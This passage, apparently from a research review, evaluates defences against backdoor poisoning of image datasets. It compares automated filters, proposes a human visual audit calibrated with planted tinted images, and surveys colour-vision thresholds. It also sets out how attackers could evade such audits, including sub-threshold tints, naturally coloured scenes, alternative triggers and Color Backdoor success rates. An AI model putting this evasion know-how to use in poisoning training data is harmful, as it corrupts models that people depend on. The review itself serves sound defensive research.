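*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, an NDSS 2025 paper by Gao, Peng and colleagues, reviews the limits of all these methods. Most need clean data, an estimate of the poison rate or a particular type of trigger, and several fail when the backdoor works only on images from one source class. Gao, Peng and colleagues also tested a dataset with no poisoned images, which earlier evaluations had neglected. ASSET flagged 37% of clean CIFAR-10, about 18,500 images. This is a serious weakness because most datasets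 are presumably clean.

The alternative from Gao and colleagues, called Telltale, tracks how the model's error on each image changes during training. The method:

1. Records the error on every image after each pass through the data.
2. Discards the early passes, before the model's overall error has settled.
3. Compresses each remaining error curve into a shorter list of numbers.
4. Applies a Fourier transform, which describes each curve by the frequencies of its fluctuations.
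5. Groups images with similar results and flags the outliers.

Telltale's grouping step, unlike k-means, can return a single cluster, so it does not have to split a clean dataset in two. The method also works without trusted images or a known poison rate. It found 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned images in four dirty-label attacks and about 96% in the Narcissus attack, while flagging at most 0.61% of the clean images. On clean CIFAR-10 it flagged 1.24% of the images, or about 620. The Fourier step seems essential, since without it detection fell to 83% and false removals rose to 40%.

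Filters can also work at a much larger scale. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested filters on CC3M, a web dataset of about three million captioned images. The filters compare each example's features with those of its nearest neighbours and remove the examples that fit in worst. Removing 1% of the data stopped attacks with patch triggers, and removing 5% stopped attacks with several other kinds.

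The table compares results for a blended pattern, which covers the whole image and so resembles a tint more than the other triggers tested. None of the tests used a uniform colour shift, which some filters handle much worse, as a later section shows. The first four rows come from Pan and colleagues, who poisoned 5% of the images, and the last from Gao and colleagues, who poisoned 1%.

| Filter | What the user must supply | Poisoned images found | Clean images removed |
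|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Estimated number of poisoned images | 99.8% | 2.6% |
| SPECTRE | Estimated number of poisoned images | 99.8% | 2.6% |
| Activation clustering | A rule for judging clusters | 65.4% | 44.9% |
| ASSET | Trusted clean images | 100% | 0.0% |
| Telltale | Neither of these estimates nor trusted images | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The 2.6% for spectral signatures and SPECTRE comes from removing 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images across the whole dataset, and a real user would not know that true number. In both studies the researchers' own method performed best, as often happens in this field. Still, Gao and colleagues found that ASSET caught 91% of the Narcissus images, close to the 92% its developers reported, so at least that result has been reproduced.

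### Where the trusted images come from

Several filters need a set of clean images, and somebody has to establish that the images are clean. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) see this as a bigger problem than the size of the set. They cite earlier tests by Zeng and colleagues, in which five defences failed badly when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of the defences perform worse than random selection.

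Suppose a user picks 100 images at random from a dataset with a poison rate of 1%. The chance that at least one is poisoned is 63%. If inspectors with the same error rates as the professionals in Zeng and colleagues' study first checked the candidate images for clean-label poisoning, the chance would fall only to 61%. Using photographs from a trusted source would avoid the problem, but they would have to resemble the suspect data closely, or the filter might mistake ordinary differences for poisoning.

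Han and colleagues propose SAGE, a filter that compares each suspect image with a small set of images already confirmed as clean or poisoned, giving the most similar ones the most weight. In CIFAR-10 tests of triggerless attacks that aim to make the model misclassify one particular image, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the data. It was also the only filter in the study to suppress four clean-label backdoor attacks without discarding too much data. But somebody has to find the first few poisoned images, so a filter of this kind depends on inspection or some other investigation.

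### The cost of false removals

A filter can remove some clean images by mistake without doing much harm, because losing 2% of a large dataset usually matters little. When Pan and colleagues trained models on data filtered by ASSET, accuracy on clean images was about the same as without filtering. A program can also delete 1,000 images without anyone examining them.

However, some kinds of clean image are more likely to be lost than others. In two of their tests, Gao and colleagues found that the model misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale had wrongly flagged. Some of these may have been poorly labelled, but others could be rare and useful examples, such as a traffic sign photographed at dusk.

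## The view that audits designed from visual thresholds add protection

When inspectors look casually through a dataset and find nothing, the images may be clean, or the inspectors may have been unable to see the trigger. An audit designed from visual thresholds would reduce this doubt by measuring what its inspectors can see. If they usually flag test images with a tint of a certain strength and find no such tint in a large enough sample, the dataset's owner can conclude that images with a tint that strong are rare or absent. The designers choose that strength, the audit's detection limit, in advance.

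The limit would also force attackers who expect the audit to use fainter triggers, which often work less well, as the experiments in *IU* showed. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, found a similar trade-off when they added faint noise to photographs of faces. In one test, their most effective method never worked when each pixel value could change by at most 8 units, but worked 85% of the time when the maximum was 16. In another test, a maximum of 8 units was enough for a 97% success rate. Neither paper tested a uniform tint.

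Nobody appears to have proposed or tried such an audit as a whole. The design below combines methods already used in vision research, image compression and airport security. Zeng and colleagues came closest to a trial when they had professionals inspect training data, but they report no colour-vision test, control of the screens or planted images of known strength.

The closest existing procedure is in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which studied images altered to fool an already trained model. Participants rated images one at a time from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Images altered by three colour-changing attacks averaged between −1.06 and −1.69, while real photographs averaged about +0.9 to +1.0. People can therefore recognise colour tampering without seeing the original, at least when it is strong. Many of these changes were far more conspicuous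 than a faint tint, partly because the researchers chose a target model that is unusually hard to fool.

### The protocol

An audit of this kind would have eight steps:

1. Choose the smallest colour change that the audit should be able to exclude.
2. Test the inspectors' colour vision and train them on obvious examples.
3. Fix the display, the size of the images and the viewing distance.
4. Draw a random sample of images from every label.
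5. Mix in clean control images and images with planted colour shifts.
6. Record a judgement for every image.
7. Estimate the hit rate, h, from the planted images and the false-alarm rate, f, from the controls.
8. Investigate the images that inspectors flagged.

The audit's designers have to specify the detection limit as a number, along with the colour-difference formula, the directions of colour change the audit covers, and the required hit rate. A hypothetical limit is a shift towards red that averages 4 CIEDE2000 units over the image and that inspectors flag at least half the time. The limit uses an average because the same change in pixel values produces a different colour difference (ΔE) on different colours.

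Asking inspectors whether they have normal colour vision is not enough to screen them. In the first experiment by Fazlija and colleagues, 17 of 128 recruits failed a five-image test modelled on Ishihara plates, which hide a number among coloured dots. All 17 had reported normal colour vision, although some may have failed through carelessness. Ishihara plates mainly detect red-green deficiencies, so an audit for blue or yellow tints would need another test. Designers could also measure each inspector's threshold directly. Agosti and colleagues had participants practise on obvious differences until they got at least 97% right, then collected 1,200 judgements from each person in about 30 minutes of gameplay.

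Fazlija and colleagues excluded phone users but could not control the screens their online participants used. Inspectors in an audit could avoid this problem by working in one room on calibrated monitors, with any automatic colour adjustment turned off. Viewing distance also matters because it changes the apparent size of the image. A picture 10 cm wide covers about 9.5 degrees of the visual field from 60 cm away and about 4.8 degrees from 120 cm.

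Sampling images from every class protects small classes. A simple random sample of 1,000 images from a dataset of 50,000 would include only about four from a class of 200, and an attacker might target that class. The number of images needed from each class depends on the poison rate and the hit rate, as a later section explains.

### Planted images as calibration

Airports already use planted images to test the people who inspect baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this, partly because real threats are rare. It helps airports identify officers who miss too many of the planted threats.

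Their paper also warns that visible artefacts can make the planted items look unrealistic. In an image audit, tinting a planted picture and saving it again might leave extra compression marks. Inspectors could learn to spot these marks, which would make the measured hit rate too high. Designers should therefore process controls and planted images in the same way, and use different photographs for each so that nobody can compare two versions of one picture. The controls have to come from a trusted source, and all the planted images must stay out of the training set.

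Suppose an audit mixes 1,000 images from the dataset with 400 clean controls and 200 images tinted exactly at the detection limit. An inspector flags 120 of the planted images and 40 of the controls, which gives estimates of h = 60% and f = 10%, and a d′ of about 1.5. If the judgements are independent, the 95% interval for h runs from 53% to 67%, so a careful auditor would use 53% to calculate what the audit could have missed. Planting tints of several strengths would show how the hit rate changes with strength. The planted images would also make altered images less rare, which may help inspectors for reasons discussed in a later section.

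Participants in the study by Fazlija and colleagues took about 18 minutes to complete the preliminary checks and rate 106 images. At that pace, one person would need about four and a half hours, not counting breaks, to rate the 1,600 images in this example. The researchers also included six attention checks, such as an image with a written instruction to choose a particular rating, and excluded anyone who failed two or more.

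A five-point rating is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because the same judgements give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at each cut-off. The auditor can flag only images rated "definitely modified", or also those rated "probably modified", depending on how many flags are manageable.

Fazlija and colleagues also point out that finding no significant difference between the ratings of real and altered images does not show that the two look alike, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. They therefore test whether the average ratings differ by less than 0.2 points. Likewise, an auditor who finds no poisoned images needs evidence that the inspectors would have flagged any that were present.

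### Wrong labels and wrong colours

Inspectors should assess separately whether each image's label fits its content and whether its colour looks wrong. The first check can expose dirty-label images without any judgement of colour.

Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that professionals caught images mainly because of their false labels. They caught 91.7% of images that had only a false label, about the same share as when a trigger was also present. However, the professionals gave a single answer about whether an image was clean and matched its label. Separate answers would have shown how many of their false alarms came from doubts about the label and how many from the look of the picture.

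Colour thresholds matter most for clean-label poisoning. Suppose inspectors catch 89% of dirty-label images by their labels and half of all tinted images by their colour, and the two kinds of error are independent. Checking colour would raise the hit rate for dirty-label images only from 89% to about 95%. For clean-label images, which have correct labels, it would raise the rate from zero to 50%.

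Software can take over part of the label check. *VDC* (2023) uses multimodal language models, which accept pictures and text, to find images whose content does not match their labels. Software may also be able to do part of the colour check. Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 89% to 95% of the images from the three colour attacks as modified and 96% of the real ones as real. Auditors could use planted images to calibrate such a model, as they would for a human inspector, so calibration is not in itself a reason to prefer people.

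### Display aids

Engineers who study image compression have developed ways to make small changes easier to see. Men, Lin and colleagues tested three of them in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021): amplifying the difference between an image and its original, enlarging the image, and rapidly alternating the two versions in the same place. From more than 1.7 million responses, they found that these aids generally made people better at telling images apart. A change that measures 1.5 just noticeable differences (JND) in a plain comparison might measure as much as 3 JND with an aid.

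According to *JPEG AIC2026* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 29170-3 now combines plain comparisons with aided ones. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) gives typical settings for the aided comparisons, in which the software doubles the pixel differences, enlarges a crop of half the image's size, and switches between the original and the altered version every 100 milliseconds.

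Amplifying differences and alternating between versions both require the original image, which an auditor usually doesn't have. Software could exaggerate the colours of a single photograph, but that would exaggerate its natural colour cast along with any trigger. If the trigger's colour shift and the natural cast both double, the d′ in the earlier example stays at 0.2. Amplification helps when a shift is too faint to see, but not when it is hard to distinguish from the natural variation among photographs.

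Enlarging an image also has limits. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) tested whether people noticed faint text in a screenshot of a mobile app. None of the 186 participants noticed it at first, and 37.1% could not see it even after learning where to look. About 21.5% could see it only after zooming in or raising the brightness. At six times the original size, 35.5% still reported seeing nothing. A uniform tint has no small details to enlarge, so zooming would probably help even less.

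Showing auditors a grid of images from one class seems more promising. A reddish speed-limit sign might stand out among 24 others, because the others show how white the background usually looks. This should work less well for dogs or cars, which come in many colours, and it could fail if most of the grid were tinted. Neighbouring colours also affect how a colour looks, so a grid can create false alarms.

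Comparing an image with a trusted copy removes the uncertainty about its natural colour. But a program can compare them more precisely than a person can, and the owner could train on the trusted copy instead. Human comparison is mainly useful when the copies differ for reasons other than tampering, such as compression. Even then, it can fail for very faint triggers. When volunteers in the *Megatron* study compared poisoned images with clean versions, more than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9 out of 5 for similarity.

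Each aid changes the task and therefore the threshold. A hit rate measured on single images does not apply to a grid, and a threshold measured with rapid alternation would greatly overstate the sensitivity of an ordinary audit. Inspectors have to see the planted images with the same aids, at the same size and for the same time as the rest of the sample.

### Following up flagged images

Most flags will be false alarms. If 1% of the 1,000 sampled images were poisoned and the inspector had the rates estimated above, the inspector would be expected to flag 6 poisoned images and 99 clean ones. Airports face the same problem. According to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, a suspicious X-ray image leads to a secondary search, typically an explosive trace test and a hand search.

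A second inspector could review the flagged images without knowing what the first one thought. This would remove some false alarms, but fewer than if the two made mistakes independently, since a photograph taken at sunset may look odd to both. The auditor could then look for the original photograph online or in an archive and measure the difference. If several flagged images in one class differ from their originals by the same amount of red, natural lighting is an unlikely explanation. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) notes that even a simple check of pixel values could expose a pattern that appears in the same place in every poisoned image.

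Confirming one poisoned image would be worth much more than removing it, because the owner could then quarantine its source, inspect the rest of its class or apply a filter to that class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that someone who suspects a backdoor will also test the model more rigorously and be more suspicious of its outputs for that class. The confirmed image could also serve as an example for SAGE, a filter that Han and colleagues designed to find similar images. They found that the spread of verified clean images across classes mattered more than their number, which is another reason to sample every label. However, none of their seven attacks used a uniform tint, so it is unclear whether SAGE would find other tinted images.

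### An attacker who knows the audit

One objection is that an attacker will learn the detection limit and keep triggers below it. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* already recommends that attackers use knowledge of human vision to hide triggers. Keeping the limit secret might help a little, but an attacker can estimate it from published research.

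An attacker who stays below the limit can still be caught, because the hit rate falls gradually as the tint weakens. If d′ is proportional to the tint's strength, the inspector who flagged 60% of planted images at the limit, with 10% false alarms, would still flag 30% at half that strength and 18% at a quarter. An attacker who needs hundreds of poisoned images therefore still risks exposure, although follow-up becomes harder as planted images make up a smaller share of those flagged.

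However, the attacker could tint only photographs in which the colour looks natural, such as street scenes at dusk. If the designers planted their tints in randomly chosen photographs, they would then overestimate the hit rate, so they should include difficult cases and report them separately. The attacker could also switch to a trigger that the audit was not calibrated for, such as a slight warp. In the attack that Dao and colleagues studied, the poisoned images do not contain the trigger, only faint noise that teaches the model to respond to it.

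The detection limit also does not stop an attacker from activating the backdoor later with a stronger tint. It restricts only the tint in the training data, so how well it deters attackers depends on how faint that tint can be before the model stops learning the backdoor.

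## How large a colour change people can see in a photograph

Audit designers need to know the smallest tint that inspectors can see. Vision scientists have studied colour discrimination for more than a century, but mostly with plain patches, and nearly always with a reference for the observer to compare against. An inspector has a photograph but not the original, so the published thresholds need some adjustment before they can be applied to an audit.

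### Thresholds for plain colours

The most thorough measurements come from a recent odd-one-out experiment by Hong and colleagues. Each of the eight observers judged about 12,000 sets of three objects, seeing each set for one second. The researchers fitted a model to about 6,000 of each person's trials, assuming that the precision of colour vision changes smoothly from one colour to the next. They measured thresholds directly at 25 colours per person using the other 6,000. The model's predictions agreed well with these thresholds (average correlation 0.84).

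Thresholds were smallest near the background grey, to which the observers' eyes had adapted, and grew with distance from it. They also depended on the direction of the change. Around a colour such as orange, people could usually detect smaller changes in hue (towards red or yellow) than in chroma (stronger or paler). Agosti and colleagues found the same asymmetry for orange, though not clearly for purple, in a game that showed each set of patches for half a second.

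A colour difference (ΔE) of 2.5 roughly matched the thresholds that Hong and colleagues measured, but it isn't a constant of human vision. To draw their ellipses at about the same size as David MacAdam's classic ones from 1942, they enlarged MacAdam's ten times and their own only twice, which implies that their thresholds were about five times larger. Smaller ellipses are expected from MacAdam's method, because they show the spread of an observer's matches when adjusting one colour to match another. Still, a difference this large is a reason not to copy a threshold from one task to another.

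### Why the 1976 formula fits poorly

The 2.5-unit figure also depends on the colour-difference formula. Under the 1976 formula, colours 2.5 units from a given colour, at equal lightness, form a circle of the same size everywhere in CIELAB. The measured contours were small near grey and long and narrow elsewhere, pointing towards grey. Hong and colleagues found that the 1976 circles bore "little resemblance" to the measured contours.

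Later formulae correct for this. The 1994 formula divides a difference in chroma by 1 + 0.045C and a difference in hue by 1 + 0.015C, where C is the chroma of the reference colour. For grey, C is 0, so both divisors are 1. For a strong colour with C = 40, the divisors are 2.8 and 1.6, so a ΔE of 2.5 allows a change of 7 CIELAB units in chroma but only 4 in hue. The contours therefore grow with distance from grey and stretch along the chroma direction, as they should. CIEDE2000 also scales differences by chroma, but gives more weight to red-green differences near grey and adds a correction for blues. Both newer formulae came much closer to the measured thresholds.

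A tint that shifts a grey road and a bright orange sign by the same distance under the 1976 formula could be visible on the road but invisible on the sign. An audit should therefore set its detection limit with one of the newer formulae, and inspectors should look for a tint in the greys.

### Thresholds for whole photographs

In *Visual sensitivity to color errors in images of natural scenes*, Aldaba, Linhares and colleagues (2006) added colour errors of various sizes to nine pictures and had observers compare the results with the originals on a calibrated screen. On average, observers needed a difference of about 2.2 CIELAB units to tell the two apart. *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments* (Foster and Reeves, 2022) uses this figure. Foster and Reeves note that the usual value for isolated colour samples is lower, at about 1.0, and that other experiments on whole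 scenes have also given values below 2.2.

The nine pictures varied widely around this average. Most of the variation disappeared when Aldaba and colleagues measured the errors in S-CIELAB, a version of CIELAB that first blurs each picture roughly as the eye does, with more blur for colour than for lightness. Errors in fine detail were presumably hard to see, and some pictures had more of them than others. A uniform tint has no fine detail for the eye to blur, so 2.2 units is a plausible threshold for noticing a tint when the tinted picture is beside the original, although the errors in this study were not uniform tints.

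Yoonessi and Kingdom (2008) tested uniform colour changes in *Comparison of sensitivity to color changes in natural and phase-scrambled scenes*. They used 50 photographs of forests, fruit, buildings and other everyday scenes, each 9 cm wide on the screen. One of their changes shifted every pixel by the same amount in a space built on the logarithms of the eye's cone responses. This multiplies the responses by fixed factors, roughly as a change of lighting would. On each trial, observers saw two pairs of pictures for a quarter of a second each and had to say which pair contained an altered copy rather than two identical pictures.

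The researchers also tested scrambled versions of the photographs, which kept the amount of detail at each scale but destroyed the objects. The threshold for 75% correct answers was about 17% higher for these than for the real photographs. Yoonessi and Kingdom (2009) repeated the comparison with five observers instead of three in *Dichoptic difference thresholds for uniform color changes applied to natural scenes*, and found thresholds about 39% higher for the scrambled versions. The likely reason is that real scenes contain smooth areas with clear edges, such as walls and sky, where a colour change is easier to see. This fits the advice to attackers, mentioned earlier, to hide triggers in pictures with busy backgrounds.

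Both studies reported thresholds as an average distance between pixels, which can't be converted to ΔE without the pictures. So they show which photographs make a tint easier to see, but not how large the tint must be in CIELAB units. The first study found no significant difference between shifts in lightness, red-green and blue-yellow, but with three observers it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

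Hansen, Giesel and Gegenfurtner (2008) found that people discriminate colours differently in natural textures than in plain patches when the colours centre on the grey to which the eye has adapted. They found no significant difference for colours further from that grey. Thresholds measured with patches may thus be least reliable for greyish pictures, where people are otherwise best at discriminating colours.

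### Judging a photograph without the original

All these observers had an original to compare with, which an auditor lacks. Their thresholds therefore don't measure how well people can judge what a picture should look like when they see it alone.

People can detect some distortions without seeing the original photograph. In *Detection of chromatic and luminance distortions in natural scenes*, Jennings, Wang and colleagues warped photographs by stretching and squeezing them in waves. Observers saw two pictures in turn and picked the warped one. They did just as well when the unwarped picture showed a different scene as when it showed the same one, which suggests that they compared the warped picture with a general sense of how scenes look. The participants who spotted WaNet's bent traffic signs without the originals probably did the same.

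Unlike a warp, a tint usually looks natural. Trees, for example, are often bluish, yellowish or grey, but rarely wavy. The earlier evidence that people recognise colour tampering in single images comes mainly from changes that were large or left a visible grain. None of these studies measured how strong a faint, uniform tint must be before people notice it in a single photograph. Research on lighting supports the inference that it must be well above 2.2 units.

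### How lighting hides a uniform shift

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the light falling on it. Colour constancy is the tendency of surfaces to keep their apparent colour when the lighting changes. It is incomplete, and Foster and Reeves report a typical level of about 0.74 from more than 60 measurements, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect constancy). But it is strong enough to make an auditor's task harder, because the visual processes that compensate for the colour of the light can also compensate for a tint in a photograph.

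Foster and Reeves illustrate this with two versions of a garden scene, one in average daylight and one in the light of a setting sun. When the two are side by side, a small grey sphere looks bluish in one and orange in the other. If a viewer saw them one after the other, with eyes adapted to each, the sphere should look much the same in both, although purple and orange flowers would probably still differ. In the same way, an auditor could stop noticing that a white shirt looks pink, which is the most obvious clue.

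Virtanen, Olkkonen and Saarela (2025) tested how well people distinguish changes in surface colour from changes in lighting in *The effect of illumination cues on color constancy in simultaneous identification*. Nine observers watched a computer-generated object change colour and said whether the surface, the lighting or both had changed. The colours were matched so that a step in either produced the same change in the light from the object, and observers could tell them apart only by the surroundings. Observers rarely mistook a new surface for new lighting, but new lighting biased their judgements of the surface. They identified surface changes better when the object had a visible background.

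In that experiment, a new surface colour affected one object, while new lighting also affected the background. A uniform tint changes the whole picture, so it follows the pattern that people associate with lighting. It also need not imitate lighting exactly to pass for it. In *A simple perceptual model of surface colours in naturalistic scenes*, Karimipour and Witzel (2021) asked 370 people online to tell physically accurate pictures of relit scenes from simplified ones. They did no better than chance under all the lights with smooth spectra like that of daylight. However, the simplified method used a separate formula for each surface, so it was closer to real lighting than a uniform tint would be.

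Adding a fixed amount of red, green or blue to every pixel affects a photograph differently from coloured lighting. A bluer light turns white objects blue, but a pixel that already has a blue value of 255 cannot go higher. Adding 8 to blue also has a larger relative effect in the shadows. By calculation, it raises the blue light from a mid-grey pixel by 14% and from a dark pixel at (20, 20, 20) by 66%. Bluish shadows beside untinted highlights might therefore reveal the tint, but sunlit scenes under a blue sky have them too.

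### The daylight line

Natural light varies mostly between yellowish and bluish, along a line called the daylight locus. People are particularly tolerant of changes along this line. Pearce, Crichton and colleagues (2014) measured this tolerance in *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability…*, using a box of real objects under adjustable lamps. Eight observers saw the box under one light for two seconds, then under two more lights in turn, and chose the one that matched the first.

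To be right 75% of the time, participants needed a difference of 10.7 units towards green, 17.9 towards red, 18.0 towards yellow and 25.7 towards blue. These are units of CIELUV, a colour space that CIE introduced alongside CIELAB, and they are not interchangeable with CIELAB units. By calculation, the blue threshold corresponds to a change from ordinary daylight at a colour temperature of 6,700 kelvin to much bluer daylight at about 9,000 kelvin.

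Observers chose correctly 76% of the time when grey card lined the box and 69% when a patchwork of colours did. Busy surroundings again made a uniform change harder to see. Whether the box held real fruit, unfamiliar shapes or nothing made no significant difference. This suggests that familiar objects, such as bananas, may not help auditors much in spotting a tint, although these observers had less need of them because they could compare the whole scene with one they had just seen.

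Radonjić, Pearce and colleagues repeated the test in a real box and a computer-generated copy (*Illumination discrimination in real and simulated scenes*, 2016). Thresholds were almost identical in the two, and people were again worst at noticing bluer light. Thresholds were lower than in the earlier study, but those near the top of the range, at 15 units, were still about three times the 4.5 units the team estimated as a just-noticeable difference (JND) for plain colours. The results also hold for pictures of natural scenes, where *Robust colour constancy in red-green dichromats* reports thresholds along the daylight line similar to those of Pearce and colleagues.

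People's poor sensitivity to changes towards blue varies with the scene. When Radonjić and colleagues gave the surfaces mostly yellowish-green colours, people needed a larger change towards blue to notice it. In a reddish-blue scene, they needed a smaller change towards red. A detection limit measured on pictures of frogs might therefore not hold for pictures of fire engines, so auditors should plant test images in every class they want to cover.

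In these experiments, the observer had seen the original lighting less than four seconds earlier and knew that only the light would change. An auditor without that memory would probably do worse, most of all on blue and yellow tints, because the colours of clean photographs vary most between blue and yellow.

### Eight units of blue and eight units of green

Some attackers put their trigger in the blue channel because people are supposedly bad at seeing changes in blue. To show where this is true, the table gives the calculated effect of adding 8 units to one channel of mid-grey, (128, 128, 128), assuming sRGB and a correctly set display.

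| Change | ΔE 1976 | CIEDE2000 | Lightness difference (ΔL*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 added to red | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 added to green | 6.0 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 8 added to blue | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

On a large plain area, such as a wall or an overcast sky, the blue change is about twice the 2.2 units that observers needed to tell a picture from its original. It is smaller than the green change by either formula. It is larger than the red change by the 1976 formula and nearly equal to it by CIEDE2000. Anyone who saw the tinted wall beside the untinted one would probably notice the difference.

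Blue is hard to see in fine patterns, but this does not mean that people cannot see a uniform blue tint. If the 8 units were applied to every second pixel, in a pattern too fine for the eye to resolve its colours, only the difference in lightness could reveal the pattern. That difference is about ten times smaller for blue than for green. Jennings and colleagues found a related weakness when they showed two observers either the colour or the lightness of a scene alone. The observers needed a significantly stronger warp to notice it in the colours.

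A blue tint is harder to notice than a green one because it resembles a change in daylight. To shift the hue and strength of a grey card's colour exactly as these additions do, the lighting would have to change by a calculated 12 units in CIELUV, roughly towards bluer daylight for the blue addition and towards green for the green one. Observers in the experiment by Pearce and colleagues needed a change of 25.7 units towards blue to notice it, but only 10.7 towards green. The green change would therefore be just above their threshold, and the blue one less than halfway to it. By the lower thresholds of Radonjić and colleagues, the blue change would be much closer to visible.

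A viewer can therefore easily see the 8 added units of blue beside the original, but without it can overlook them as an effect of the weather. The comparison is approximate, because adding blue is not quite the same as changing the lighting, and a small picture on a screen does not surround the viewer, while a lit box nearly does.

### Screens, rooms and inspectors

Laboratory thresholds are measured under careful viewing conditions, and an audit that departs from those conditions will usually do worse. Hong and colleagues measured the light from their screen with a spectroradiometer, corrected its output, and found negligible drift a month later. Special hardware may not be necessary, since Agosti and colleagues were able to measure thresholds with a headset that had the usual 256 levels per colour channel. A badly adjusted screen is a bigger risk, because it gives every picture the same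 colour cast and changes the inspector's idea of what is normal.

Room light reflecting off the screen weakens colours. If a bright window added a uniform reflection equal to 10% of the screen's white, the difference made by the 8 units of blue on mid-grey would shrink from 4.6 to a calculated 3.5 CIELAB units. Inspectors should work in a dim room with no coloured light, and the picture probably should not fill the screen. People see small changes best near the colour their eyes have adapted to, so a neutral grey border would help keep their eyes from adapting to the tint itself.

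The size at which an image is viewed also matters. The objects in Hong and colleagues' experiment covered 2.5 degrees of the visual field, and the photographs in Yoonessi and Kingdom's 2008 study covered 5.7 degrees. A 32 by 32 pixel training image shown at its original size on an ordinary monitor 60 cm away covers only about 0.8 degrees. Enlarging the image makes each area of colour bigger without changing the tint, which should make the tint easier for the inspector to see.

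An auditor would normally have much longer than the quarter of a second to one second that observers had in the comparison experiments. In several seconds, an auditor can check the whites and greys in a picture one by one. But their eyes also have time to adapt, which could make a faint tint harder to see, so the extra time may not help. Short looks at many pictures might work better than long looks at a few, but this would need to be tested.

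About 8% of men of European descent inherit a red-green colour-vision deficiency. In *Color constancy for daylight illumination changes in anomalous trichromats and dichromats*, Aston, Jordan and Hurlbert (2023) compared 22 people with inherited red-green deficiencies to 22 with normal colour vision. The group with deficiencies needed significantly larger changes to notice redder or greener light, but not bluer or yellower light. An audit for red or green tints should therefore exclude inspectors with these deficiencies, but an audit for blue tints may lose little by keeping them.

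The eight observers in the study by Hong and colleagues were 22 to 30 years old. The lens of the eye yellows with age and absorbs more blue light, so the study's thresholds might be too low for older inspectors, particularly for blue tints.

### From a threshold to a hit rate

In an odd-one-out task, the threshold colour change corresponds to a sensitivity, d′, well above 1. The observer has to compare three uncertain impressions without knowing which object is different or in which direction its colour has changed, so a high score requires a large difference.

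The model that Hong and colleagues fitted can be used to calculate how large a colour difference must be, relative to the noise in perception, for people to see it. The model treats each perceived colour as the true colour plus random two-dimensional noise, and assumes that observers match the two objects that look most alike and pick the third. If the noise is the same for all three objects, a difference of one standard deviation of the noise gives only 40% correct, compared with 33% for guessing. Reaching the threshold score of 66.7% requires a difference of about 2.55 standard deviations. For a difference of this size, an inspector who knew exactly what colour to expect, and judged single images with no other source of uncertainty, would have a d′ of about 2.55.

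An auditor has another source of uncertainty, which is the natural variation among photographs. If T is the size of the tint, σᵥ the noise in the inspector's vision and σₚ the variation in clean photographs that the inspector cannot explain, then

d′ = T / √(σᵥ² + σₚ²).

A threshold of 2.5 units at 2.55 standard deviations implies that σᵥ is about 1 unit. In the earlier example, σₚ, the standard deviation of the average colour of clean photographs, was 10 units. An inspector who could predict the colours well from the objects and the weather might reduce it to 3. Both values of σₚ are assumptions. The table shows the calculated hit rates for an inspector with a false-alarm rate of 10%, assuming that the CIEDE2000 differences for mid-grey apply to the whole picture.

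| Tint | Colour difference | σₚ = 0 | σₚ = 3 | σₚ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the laboratory threshold | 2.5 | 89% | 31% | 15% |
| 8 added to blue | 4.5 | Over 99% | 56% | 20% |
| 8 added to green | 6.8 | Over 99% | 81% | 27% |

The table favours the inspector by assuming that they know which direction of colour change to look for and apply the same standard to every image. It also gives blue and green the same σₚ, although clean photographs vary more towards blue, so the true gap between the two colours is probably wider.

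The hit rates depend far more on σₚ than on eyesight. When σₚ is 10, halving the noise in the inspector's vision would raise the hit rate for the blue tint by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Better screens and sharper-eyed inspectors would therefore barely raise the hit rate in a varied collection of holiday photographs. They would help more with images taken under fixed lighting, such as product photographs or microscope slides, where the inspector knows what white should look like and the laboratory thresholds are most applicable.

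## Whether a colour trigger too faint to see can still work

An inspector's hit rate rises steeply with the strength of a tint, so an attacker wants the weakest tint that a model can still learn. If that tint is far too faint for people to see, a visual audit for colour is pointless, however good the screens are. If people would often notice it, the attacker has to trade the trigger's success against the risk of exposure. Published experiments cover several kinds of colour trigger, but few measured both how well the trigger worked and how visible it was.

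### One colour shift for every pixel

In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the attack closest to a uniform tint. They added one fixed colour shift to every pixel of some training images and labelled those images as the target class. The table shows their results for shifts in the CIELUV colour space.

| Poison rate | Success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
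|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 90.1% | – | 71.7% |
| 3% | 93.8% | 89.9% | 96.4% | 70.3% |
| 5% | 97.6% | 89.8% | 98.2% | 69.1% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 87.6% | 99.2% | 66.5% |

Even the lowest rate means 1,500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. That rate is also well above the shares of web datasets, all under 1%, that Carlini and colleagues calculated an attacker could poison for $1,000. The poisoned images also carry false labels, which inspectors usually catch without looking at the colour.

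Jiang and colleagues call the colour shift imperceptible to a defender who does not have the original image. But they also write that the original and triggered images have "extremely different color styles", and use this to explain why the backdoor survives colour augmentation. Both statements can be true if the tint is strong but looks natural. The inspector would then miss the trigger because they don't know the scene's original colours, not because the tint is too faint to see. The paper supports its claim of imperceptibility with sample pictures, not a test with observers.

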